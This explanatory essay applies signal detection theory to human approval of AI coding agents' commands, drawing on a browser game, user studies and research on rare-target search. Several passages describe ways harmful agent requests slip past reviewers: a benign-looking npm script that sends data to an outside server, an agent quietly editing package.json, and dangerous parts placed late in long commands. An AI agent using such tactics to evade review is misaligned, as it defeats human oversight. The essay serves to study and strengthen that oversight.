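The largest public set of approve-or-deny decisions on agent commands comes from a browser game by Alex Wauters. Players had 60 seconds to approve or deny the commands of a coding agent, some of them routine and some malicious. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two threats in three (66.3%, which Wauters labels "mean accuracy"). How often players missed a threat depended on its type:

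| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Persistent change | A hidden entry in the computer's list of scheduled jobs | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running foreign code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Outside the project's scope | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

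Players also blocked harmless commands. When a command pointed npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages, at a company's internal server, they blocked it 59% of the time. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

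These figures do not give a d′ without an overall false alarm rate, but they do allow a comparison between types of threat, because the harmless commands are the same for all of them and z(F) cancels out. The hit rates for destructive and out-of-scope commands, 88.3% and 65.0%, have z-values of 1.19 and 0.39. If the players are treated as one pooled approver with one threshold, sensitivity was about 0.8 standard deviations higher for destructive commands than for out-of-scope ones. A command that deletes everything is easy to recognize as harmful, while an out-of-scope command that displays a file looks like the hundreds of harmless commands that do the same.

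The absolute rates probably don't carry over to real work. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a developer would see, and the game had warned players to expect them. Players chose to take part, and one person could play many times. A wrong answer froze the game for a couple of seconds, a different penalty from the consequences of a mistake at work. Some people also skipped the game and sent invented scores straight to the server, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. It is unclear whether the totals include these scores.

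Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The game counted `cat ~/.zshrc` as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it. The command displays a file of personal settings for the command line. Many developers keep access keys in that file, but many others keep nothing secret there, and for them the game scored a correct approval as a miss. Wauters concedes that this and several other prompts were ambiguous without more context.

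### What the prompt leaves out

Players missed the harmful command `npm run analyze` most often, and 64.7% approved it. It runs whatever the project's package.json file lists under "analyze". That might be an ordinary program for measuring file sizes, but in the game the entry also sent the program's output to an outside server. Players denied this command less often than the harmless `rm -rf dist/` (35% against 45%). For that pair, d′ is about −0.25, so the harmless command tended to look more dangerous to players.

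If a prompt shows only `npm run analyze`, the malicious and ordinary versions look identical, so the two curves coincide and d′ is zero for an expert and a beginner alike. Even an approver who can open package.json and reads scripts perfectly will have mediocre sensitivity if she rarely opens the file. Suppose she opens it for 30% of requests and denies 10% of the rest on a vague suspicion. She will deny 37% of the malicious versions and 7% of the ordinary ones, for a d′ of 1.1.

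In the game, the evidence was on the screen, in the agent's log just above the prompt. Most of the players who missed the attack apparently never read the log, or read it without seeing what it meant. Players missed the game's three `npm run` commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of that type. Outside the game, checking can be much harder. A commenter quoted by Wauters pointed out that an agent could have altered package.json earlier without approval, or planted the malicious code in another file that the script calls. An approver who read the script would then find nothing wrong.

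Few developers would probably look that far, judging by their own accounts of their habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 31.8% said they check the file named in a request, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful developers are. Even developers who do check named files would find none in `npm run analyze`.

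Approvers' decisions also depend on what they believe the task requires. Wu and colleagues had participants pick out the data they thought a task needed before deciding what to share. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary.

### Confident and wrong

Extra checking helps only if it would give different results for good and bad work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who could program in Python. Each person used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect but passed the automated tests supplied with the task. In the remaining two, the code failed those tests, and a comment described the problem. The instructions warned everyone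 that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome and submitted the other 43 unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed a defect were only slightly more confident. An organisation that relied on approvers to flag their own doubtful decisions would have missed most of these errors.

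Laziness explains little of this. In 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond the supplied tests. In 23 cases, though, the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases people examined a specific risk in the requirements, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects by other routes.)

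One task shows why generic checks failed. The agent had to write a function that adds up a gym member's charges and subtracts refunds, but the defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The approver's d′ therefore depends on which check she thinks of, since the correct and defective versions can give the same total in the first check but not in the second.

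Success varied widely with the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that another function merged classes held back to back. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks. A different set of six tasks could easily have produced an overall figure much higher or lower than 39%. The study also does not report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so its results give a hit rate but no d′. Participants could run and edit the code, whereas an approver usually has less information to judge by.

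A visible failure may make people more attentive for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. They propose that future tools state what a passed test establishes and which requirements are still untested, but they have not tried this.

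## Where should the approver set the threshold?

The best threshold for denying a request depends on how common harmful requests are and on what each kind of mistake costs.

### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose an approver has looked at a request and puts the probability that it is harmful at p. If she denies it, she gains the value of a hit with probability p and pays the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If she approves it, she gains the value of a correct approval with probability 1 − p and pays the cost of a miss with probability p. Denying has the better expected outcome when

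p × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm)

or, rearranged as a condition on the odds of harm, when

p/(1 − p) > (value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, these odds are the odds before she looked, P(harmful)/P(harmless), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the same ratio of curve heights as β but taken at the impression she got. She should therefore deny when the likelihood ratio exceeds

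β* = [P(harmless)/P(harmful)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

*Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) reaches the same result by maximising expected value over many decisions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies this result to people who work with alarm systems, where the signal is also a rare bad event.

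If the two curves are equally wide, β equals exp(d′c), so the best criterion is

c* = ln β*/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Only the differences between outcomes matter. An organisation that would lose $10,000 in a leak can count that sum as the cost of a miss or as the value of a hit, but counting it as both would double it.

### A worked example

Suppose an approver has a d′ of 1.8, the figure for Yan's per-action group, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose also that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and that hits and correct approvals have a value of zero. Then β* is 999/100, or about 10, and c* is ln β*/d′ = 2.30/1.8, or 1.28. This gives z(H) = 0.9 − 1.28 = −0.38 and z(F) = −0.9 − 1.28 = −2.18. The ideal approver therefore denies about 35% of harmful requests and 1.5% of harmless ones.

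The approver lets through nearly two-thirds of the harmful requests, even though she denies anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being harmful. Any other threshold would lead to greater total losses. Before she looks at a request, the chance that it is harmful is only 1 in 1,000, so her impression has to raise the odds tenfold for her to deny it, and only about a third of harmful requests look that dangerous. Even so, only about one in 43 of her denials stops a harmful action.

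The outcome changes a great deal with the stakes and with d′. These figures are for 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, with the ideal threshold in each case:

| d′ | Cost of a miss | c* | Harmful requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Total cost | Cost of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 100 | 1.28 | 35 | 1,470 (1.5%) | 7,900 | 10,000 |
| 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 82 | 18,400 (18%) | 36,800 | 100,000 |
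| 0.8 | 100 | 2.88 | Fewer than 1 | 50 (0.05%) | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 66 | 34,500 (35%) | 68,900 | 100,000 |

When a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the severity of a miss offsets the rarity of harmful requests, and the best threshold is almost exactly neutral. At that threshold, the approver catches 82% of harmful requests but also interrupts harmless work 18,400 times.

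With a d′ of 0.8 and a cost ratio of 100, the approver should deny almost nothing, because her impressions are so unreliable that hardly any justify an interruption. She saves about 0.1% of the cost of approving everything, before counting the time she spends reading. Yan's per-action group took about eight seconds per prompt. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, eight seconds is 0.013 units, or about 1,300 units over 100,000 prompts. That cancels nearly two-thirds of the roughly 2,100 units saved by the approver with a d′ of 1.8. For the approver with a d′ of 0.8, the reading time outweighs the savings, so it would be better not to ask her.

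These results depend on the inputs, and the base rate is probably the least certain of them. A tenfold error in the base rate has practically the same effect as a tenfold error in the weight given to a miss. If a miss is weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the ideal approver with a d′ of 1.8 catches 5% of harmful requests when one request in 10,000 is harmful, and 82% when one in 100 is. The calculation also relies on the far tail of the harmless curve, where an experiment with a few dozen prompts has almost no data.

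### Better evidence or more caution?

An approver who accepts 98.5% of requests, including most of the harmful ones, may still be doing as well as anyone could with her evidence. An auditor who finds these rates therefore can't yet conclude that her threshold is wrong.

Suppose the organisation wants the approver to catch 63% of harmful requests instead of 35%, and a miss costs 100 units. If it persuades her to be more careful and her sensitivity, d′, stays at 1.8, her threshold, c, has to fall to 0.57. Her false alarm rate then rises to 7.1% and the total cost to 10,800 units, which is more than the cost of approving everything. If clearer prompts raise her d′ to 2.5 instead, she catches the same 63% at the ideal threshold, her false alarm rate stays at 1.5%, and the total cost falls to 5,200 units. Showing her the script behind a command like `npm run analyze` might raise d′ in this way.

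To know whether more caution would help, an organisation needs estimates of the approver's d′ and c, the base rate, and the harm each type of error causes, and few will have all four.

Yan's per-action group shows how hard it is to judge a threshold without knowing how bad the approver considers each error and how often they expect overreach. With 11 required actions to seven overreach actions, the group's β of about 3.3 is ideal for someone who thinks blocking a required action is about twice as bad as allowing an overreach. It is also ideal for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad but expects only 23% of requests to be overreach.

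### Do people reach the ideal threshold?

In laboratory tasks, experimenters set the base rate and the payoffs, so they can compare people's thresholds with the ideal. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews several decades of such work. People usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern engineers call "sluggish beta". They fall further short when the base rates or payoffs are more extreme, and most studies find a bigger shortfall for payoffs than for base rates. There are exceptions, including a few conditions in which people relied too much on the base rate.

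*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 319 people recruited online. Participants saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and chose the one with more dots. Before some trials they read that one side was three times as likely to be right, and before others that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The ideal β is 3 in both cases. For one of the two directions of bias, the median criterion was 0.58 when participants were told about likelihood, against an ideal of 0.76, and only 0.19 when they were told about points, against an ideal of 0.69.

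The first shortfall is relative to what participants had read. The favoured side was actually right on 66% of those trials, or odds of about two to one. The ideal value for those odds is roughly 0.48, which participants slightly overshot. They got no feedback that could have revealed this.

Inspection is closer to what an approver does. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (Chi and Drury, 1998), ten people examined the numbers printed on computer-generated images of chips and accepted or rejected each chip, under different defect rates and payoffs. Of the five models tested, expected utility (close to the rule derived above) with a correction for sluggish beta fit best. The inspectors therefore took both defect rates and payoffs into account, but gave them too little weight. Ten people are too few to show much about how this shortfall varies between inspectors.

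In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of a warning system in a simulated factory, much as an organisation might set the sensitivity of a filter. The screen showed the share of faulty products (15% or 85%) and the cost of each error. Swapping the costs of the two errors moved the ideal setting by about 1.7 in ln β, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. Learning the result of every decision did not bring them any closer to weighting the costs correctly.

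One group also saw how likely a product was to be faulty after a warning, and how likely it was to be intact without one. This group adjusted almost ideally to the share of faulty products. A group that instead saw the system's hit rate and false alarm rate did much worse. Neither kind of information made the students respond properly to costs. An approver might similarly find "one in 40 requests like this is harmful" more useful than being told how often a scanner catches malware.

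Sluggishness could make an approver too strict or too lenient. Rare harm calls for a higher threshold and costly misses for a lower one. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out that these two effects on the ideal criterion are additive. With one harmful request in 1,000 and a cost ratio of 100, ln β* is 6.9 for the base rate minus 4.6 for the costs. An approver who made half of each adjustment would have a c of 0.64 and deny too many requests. An approver who made about three-quarters of the first adjustment and a little over a quarter of the second, like Zheng's participants, would have a c of 2.2 and catch only 9% of harmful requests. The 9% is an illustration, not a forecast, because it extrapolates from odds of three to one to odds of 999 to one. Searchers also behave differently when targets are very rare, for reasons beyond sluggish beta.

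### Why people adjust too little

One explanation is that people misjudge the numbers, treating small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, measured each participant's distortions in a separate series of gambles and calculated the best threshold given those distortions. Participants' thresholds in a visual detection task were not close to these personal ideals either. A better predictor was how steeply the subjective gain rose as the threshold moved away from neutral. People seem to move further from neutral when the move looks more rewarding from there, but to stop short of the best threshold.

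People may also start out assuming that both answers are equally likely and never fully drop that assumption. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants sorted tilted ellipses into two categories. The probability of one category jumped between values from 20% to 80% every 80 to 120 trials. Participants adjusted to the changes, and their choices fitted a running average of recent trials with a constant pull toward 50%. A more complicated model, in which people reason correctly from wrong beliefs about how the probabilities change, also fitted well. Participants learned the right answer after each trial, but an approver who denies a request may never find out whether it was harmful, so she has far fewer outcomes to average.

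A third possibility is that people want to be right, even when being right less often would pay better. This would affect payoffs and leave base rates alone, which fits the larger shortfall for payoffs. It also fits the students in Botzer's study who saw how trustworthy each warning was: their settings came closest to a rule that maximises the number of correct answers and ignores costs. For approvers that rule would be a disaster. With one harmful request in 1,000 and a d′ of 1.8, the most accurate approver has a c of 3.8 and catches about 0.2% of harmful requests. (An approver who did the reverse, weighing costs at 100 to 1 and ignoring the base rate, would deny 95% of harmless requests.)

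Winterfeldt and Edwards offer a less psychological explanation, that people often lose very little by missing the best threshold. They calculate that when signals are as common as non-signals and both errors carry the same penalty, a threshold one standard deviation from the best one loses about 10% or less of the expected winnings, though the loss is 12% at a d′ of 1.8. They conclude that payoffs work as instructions, but "almost always rather feeble" ones.

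When harm is rare, setting the threshold too low raises the total cost more than setting it too high by the same amount. In the worked example with a cost ratio of 100, a threshold one standard deviation too high raises the total cost by 16%, while one equally too low raises it by 84%, because there are 999 harmless requests that could produce false alarms for every harmful one. An approver who adjusted the threshold by trial and error would have a strong incentive to stop denying too much but only a weak one to stop approving too much.

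Averages also hide large differences between people. Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, report that some people shift their threshold quite well and others fail to shift it at all. A memo about the harm from data leaks might therefore change the behaviour of only half a team, while the team's average c would suggest that everyone had shifted slightly too little.

In one session, an approver may see a file edit, a message to a client and a payment. The consequences of a mistake differ for each, so the ideal threshold does too. Most of these experiments leave out this difficulty. Rahnev and Denison describe some in which people had to detect faint and strong stimuli presented together and seemed to settle on one compromise threshold for both, though they note that the absolute position of a threshold is hard to recover from such data. If approvers do the same,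 they will be too strict with file edits and too lax with payments.

### Whose costs count?

The formula gives the best threshold for the person whose values go into it. A user who approves purchases made with her own money bears both the interruption and the loss from a bad purchase. A developer who approves commands on a company's servers also bears the delay, but if a command leaks customer records, most of the harm falls on the customers.

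Suppose a miss causes a total loss of 1,000 units, of which the approver bears 100, and a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, all of which she bears. If d′ is 1.8 and one request in 1,000 is harmful, a neutral threshold minimizes the total loss and catches 82% of harmful requests. A skilled, attentive and perfectly rational approver could still choose a threshold 1.28 standard deviations higher, because it minimizes her own loss. That threshold catches 35% of harmful requests and raises the total loss from 36,800 to 66,200 units per 100,000 requests. If she bore only 10 units of each miss, her best threshold would catch 5%.

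The mismatch can also make an approver too strict. A security officer who bears the full cost of each breach but only a tenth of the cost of each delay has a personal cost ratio of 10,000. At the threshold that is best for that officer, they deny 65% of harmless requests.

Organisations can change these private costs by assigning blame, but blame doesn't give approvers better evidence. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish a person's assigned duties from how much their actions actually affect the outcome. They point out that someone may bear full legal responsibility for harm they had little power to prevent. If an approver has a d′ of 0.8 and a miss really costs 100 units, but fear of blame makes it feel like 1,000, she will deny about 35% of harmless requests. The total cost will be 37,900 units, nearly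 four times the cost of approving everything.

Rewards can also change the threshold, since the formula adds the value of a hit to the cost of a miss. In theory, a bonus for each harmful request caught has the same effect as an equal penalty for each one missed, but the bonus may work better in practice. According to Rahnev and Denison, people set worse thresholds when wrong answers carried a cost than when they did not, even though the ideal shift was the same. Those results came from laboratory games for small sums. Botzer and colleagues note, however, that real quality control teams often get no reward for catching a fault but are responsible for both kinds of error.

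Making denials less disruptive may be easier than making approvers care more about other people's losses. Making a false alarm one-tenth as disruptive has the same effect on the ideal threshold as making a miss ten times as harmful. Claude Code lets approvers attach a comment to a denial, which makes the denial less disruptive because the agent keeps working.

An organisation could check whether approvers share its view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm by asking them to estimate the chance that each request is harmful before they answer it. An approver who puts the chance at 5% and still approves is acting as if a miss were less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the organisation considers a miss 1,000 times as bad, the approver may have understood the request correctly, and a course on dangerous commands would not resolve the disagreement.

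## What happens when harmful requests are rare?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which someone looks through a picture for a target and answers "present" or "absent". For an approver, "present" corresponds to a denial and "absent" to an approval.

### Searching for tools

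In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered displays, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, and told them after each answer whether they were right. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment to find out why. Twenty people each looked through 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 grey, blurred objects for a tool such as a hammer or a drill. They could take as long as they liked. They got no feedback, but a message before each set of 200 displays told them how common tools would be. Half of them could also press a key to reverse their previous answer. The other ten, who had no such key, produced these results:

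| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

The last two columns were calculated by applying the formulas for d′ and c to the group's rates. Misses tripled while d′ stayed the same. The criterion rose by 0.78, about three-quarters of the ideal shift for that change in base rate. The close match between the three d′ values is partly luck, since they rest on only about seven, four and six false alarms.

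Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with 40–60% targets and one with 1–30%. The criterion was much higher when targets were rare, by an average of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) on Hedges' g. This measure divides a difference by the spread of individual scores, so c itself did not necessarily rise by 1.80. The difference in d′ was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices did.

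The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which could mean that some weak results never reached print, although Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a likelier cause. They could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had 2–5% targets and very few had less than 1%, so the evidence thins out where many approvers probably work. (The browser game's 34% threat rate would not even count as low.)

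Sensitivity could also have fallen even though d′ stayed constant. The simple formula for d′ assumes that targets and non-targets give equally varied impressions, and X-ray inspection seems to violate that assumption. When 31 security officers inspected simulated baggage under instructions that changed how readily they reported a threat, d′ fell as they reported more readily. A measure that treats the target curve as about 1.7 times as wide as the non-target curve stayed constant. If the same ratio applied to Fleck and Mitroff's tools, the distance between the curves would fall from 4.6 to 4.1 as tools became rare. A study of approvers that finds an unchanged d′ at low base rates should check that result with confidence ratings.

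### A higher threshold or a shorter look

A searcher could miss rare targets by demanding more evidence before calling something a target, or by giving up the search sooner. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert separated these two explanations in 2010 using simulated baggage. When 98% of bags contained a target, people made many false alarms. Their "present" answers were no faster than usual, but their rare "absent" answers became much slower. This counts against the idea that people simply speed up whichever answer they give most often. In a second experiment, the share of bags with targets fell smoothly from 100% to zero over 500 bags and then rose again. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with that share, but d′ and the time for "present" answers did not.

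They concluded that rarity changes two thresholds. The first is the evidence a person needs to identify an item as a target. The second, which they call the quitting threshold, determines how long the person searches before answering "absent".

For a long command, it matters whether an approver responds to rarer harm by demanding stronger evidence or by reading less. Suppose a command has ten parts, and the harmful version contains one dangerous part, equally likely to be anywhere. If the approver reads the dangerous part, she recognises it 90% of the time. Each harmless part she reads has a 1% chance of making her deny the command. When harm becomes rare, she might still read all ten parts but demand stronger evidence, or keep her standard but stop after six parts.

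| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all ten parts | 91% | 9.6% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Reads all ten, demands more evidence | 57% | 0.3% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Reads six, same evidence | 57% | 5.9% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Both changes let 43% of harmful commands through, but their other effects differ. Demanding more evidence almost eliminates false alarms and leaves d′ roughly where it was (the small rise comes from combining ten separate judgements into one). Stopping early lowers d′ and raises c, and approvals come sooner while denials take no longer than before. An attacker can exploit a reviewer who stops early by always putting the dangerous part among the last four. The harmful and harmless versions then look the same to her, so her d′ is zero. Telling her to be more suspicious would only make her deny more commands based on the first six parts.

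Laboratory searchers seem to do both. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they answer "absent" faster when targets are rare and look at fewer objects in each bag. But their fairly stable d′ suggests that the identification threshold accounts for more of the misses. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) supports this with displays that changed continuously, so observers had no separate search to abandon. Low prevalence increased misses about as much there as in still pictures. This may not extend to a 200-line script. Searching a display of 18 objects takes a few seconds, but reading a script takes minutes, so stopping early saves far more effort with the script.

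Wolfe and Van Wert's model also assumes that people who stop without finding a target always answer "absent". *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) argues that this can't explain the very high false alarm rates seen when targets are common. In its experiments, people sometimes guessed "present", depending on how common targets were and how much of the display they had inspected. An approver who gives up halfway through a 10,000-character command also has to guess, and if she believes that harm is rare, she will approve.

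### Slips and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff argued that in many of the misses, people had noticed the tool but had pressed "absent" so often that they pressed it again before they could stop themselves. After missing a rare tool, people slowed down by 161 milliseconds, even though they had received no feedback that they were wrong.

The group with the correction key gives stronger evidence. They at first missed 27% of the rare tools, about as many as the other group, but then corrected about 34 of 54 misses, which lowered the miss rate to 10%. After corrections, the miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10% as tools became rarer, and the differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors in searches that people can correct. Ten people are too few to establish that, and the rise from 4% to 10% could well be real.

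Two replies narrowed the claim. Anina Rich, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2008 that the cause of the misses depends on the type of search. Making people wait before answering eliminated the low-prevalence effect when the target stood out at a glance, but it did not help when they had to check items one by one. In those searches, people seemed to miss targets because they stopped looking too soon. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers in a harder search through simulated luggage, and people still missed many rare targets.

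Both kinds of miss probably occur at approval prompts. One person may press Yes and notice `rm -rf /` a moment too late, while another may never notice that a package name has one wrong letter. Delaying the action for a few seconds after approval, with a button to cancel it, would help only the first person.

Inattention may also explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which would produce lapses in an approver.

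Lapses alone can't explain Fleck and Mitroff's results, however. For lapses to raise the miss rate from 10% to 31%, people would have had to answer "absent" without looking on about 23% of displays. False alarms would then also have fallen by 23%, to 0.54%, which is about 53 in the rare-tool block, but there were only about six. People must also have demanded more evidence before answering "present" on the displays they did examine.

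### Airport screeners and radiologists

Training does not eliminate the effect. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the simulated bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

Breast cancer screening comes closer to real working conditions. Three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but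 only 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Rarity may not explain all of the difference, because the radiologists also knew that the later session was research and that no patient was waiting for the result.

David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence made no significant difference to how accurately radiologists detected disease. This result doesn't rule out a shift in threshold, because they measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds at once. The area would stay the same even if rarity made every radiologist much more reluctant to report disease.

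How rare each kind of threat is may matter as much as how rare threats are overall. Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed data from a phone game in which players search X-rayed bags for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. An approver who denies a destructive command every week might still be unprepared for a scheduled job that steals data, if such a job appears only once a year.

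People seem no better at spotting rare targets when those targets are dangerous. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would miss rare snakes less often than rare rabbits, and found no such advantage.

### Phishing email

A phishing email imitates a legitimate message to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that stops more attacks makes the reader worse at catching the ones that get through.

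At 1%, each participant saw only three attacks, so an individual hit rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. A fall in the hit rate alone also doesn't show whether d′ fell or c rose. Still, the result shows that the effect extends from pictures to messages that people read for meaning.

Telling people the base rate may not change their performance much. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) used signal detection theory to compare how people judge whether an email is phishing with how they decide what to do about it. Some participants were told how many of the emails were phishing, but their performance did not differ from that of participants who weren't. Performance did differ between judging and acting, so studies that ask only for a judgement may give the wrong response criterion (c) for someone who has to act. People acted cautiously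 but remained vulnerable because their ability to recognise phishing was so limited.

Many phishing tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than an ordinary inbox. *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, for example, uses 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. Such a test can compare people's sensitivity, but hit rates will probably be lower for ordinary email.

Email is the closest well-studied analogue to an approval prompt. Both arrive in a long stream of mostly harmless items while the person is trying to do something else. In both, one click can cause harm, and an attacker may have chosen the words. People also respond to both partly out of routine. *Many phish in the 𝒞* argues that if everyone weighed the pros and cons before opening an email, an attacker could do little to improve a campaign's success. Real attackers succeed by imitating the normal flow of work, which triggers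 an automatic response. An agent's harmful request may already be part of that flow, with no imitation needed.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A person can leave a doubtful email until tomorrow with little harm, but an unanswered prompt can stop the agent, so approvers should lean more toward accepting than email users do. The approver also usually knows what task the agent is working on and can check the request against it, which raises d′. Email users have no such standard for messages from strangers. But a harmful request can be an honest mistake by the agent, with none of the odd addresses or false urgency that people learn to look for in phishing, and this lowers d′. Email studies can't show which of these two effects on d′ is larger.

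### When people start to see more threats

Under other conditions, rarity makes people report more threats. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from very blue to very purple and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces. When people judged whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical, they began to reject innocuous ones they would have accepted earlier as unethical ones became rare. The shift occurred even when people were warned about it or paid to resist it. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. An approver who shifted this way would have a lower c and deny more harmless requests.

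Feedback explains much of the difference between these results. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who got feedback after each answer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Another 98 people, who got no feedback, missed about the same share at both rates but made more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and lower their threshold to compensate.

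A full reversal is uncommon in practical tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both groups were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare, but neither group's criterion shifted significantly without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) found a similar pattern for skin lesions, with a slight reversal that was not statistically significant.

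Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants got none and still missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare. But they knew from a message that tools would be rare. Believing that targets are rare, whatever the source of the belief, seems to raise the threshold. People who don't know that targets are rare, and who see only a long run of their own "absent" answers, may start to doubt themselves.

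Approvers rarely learn for certain whether an answer was right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, notes that there would be no need for a human screener if anyone already knew the right answer. When approvers allow a harmless request, the work continues with no visible harm, and the same may happen when they allow a data leak. Approving seems right in both cases, and approvers never see what a denied request would have done. This feedback should teach them that harm is rare, perhaps even rarer than it is, so the low-prevalence effect seems the more likely outcome.

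Concept change is most plausible when the category is vague and the approver has not learned what to expect. "Goes beyond the task" is much vaguer than "deletes every file on the machine". A new reviewer who has not seen a clear case of overreach for a week might start denying calendar changes that she would have approved on her first day. This is a guess until someone tests it with approval prompts.

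### Bursts of threats and planted tests

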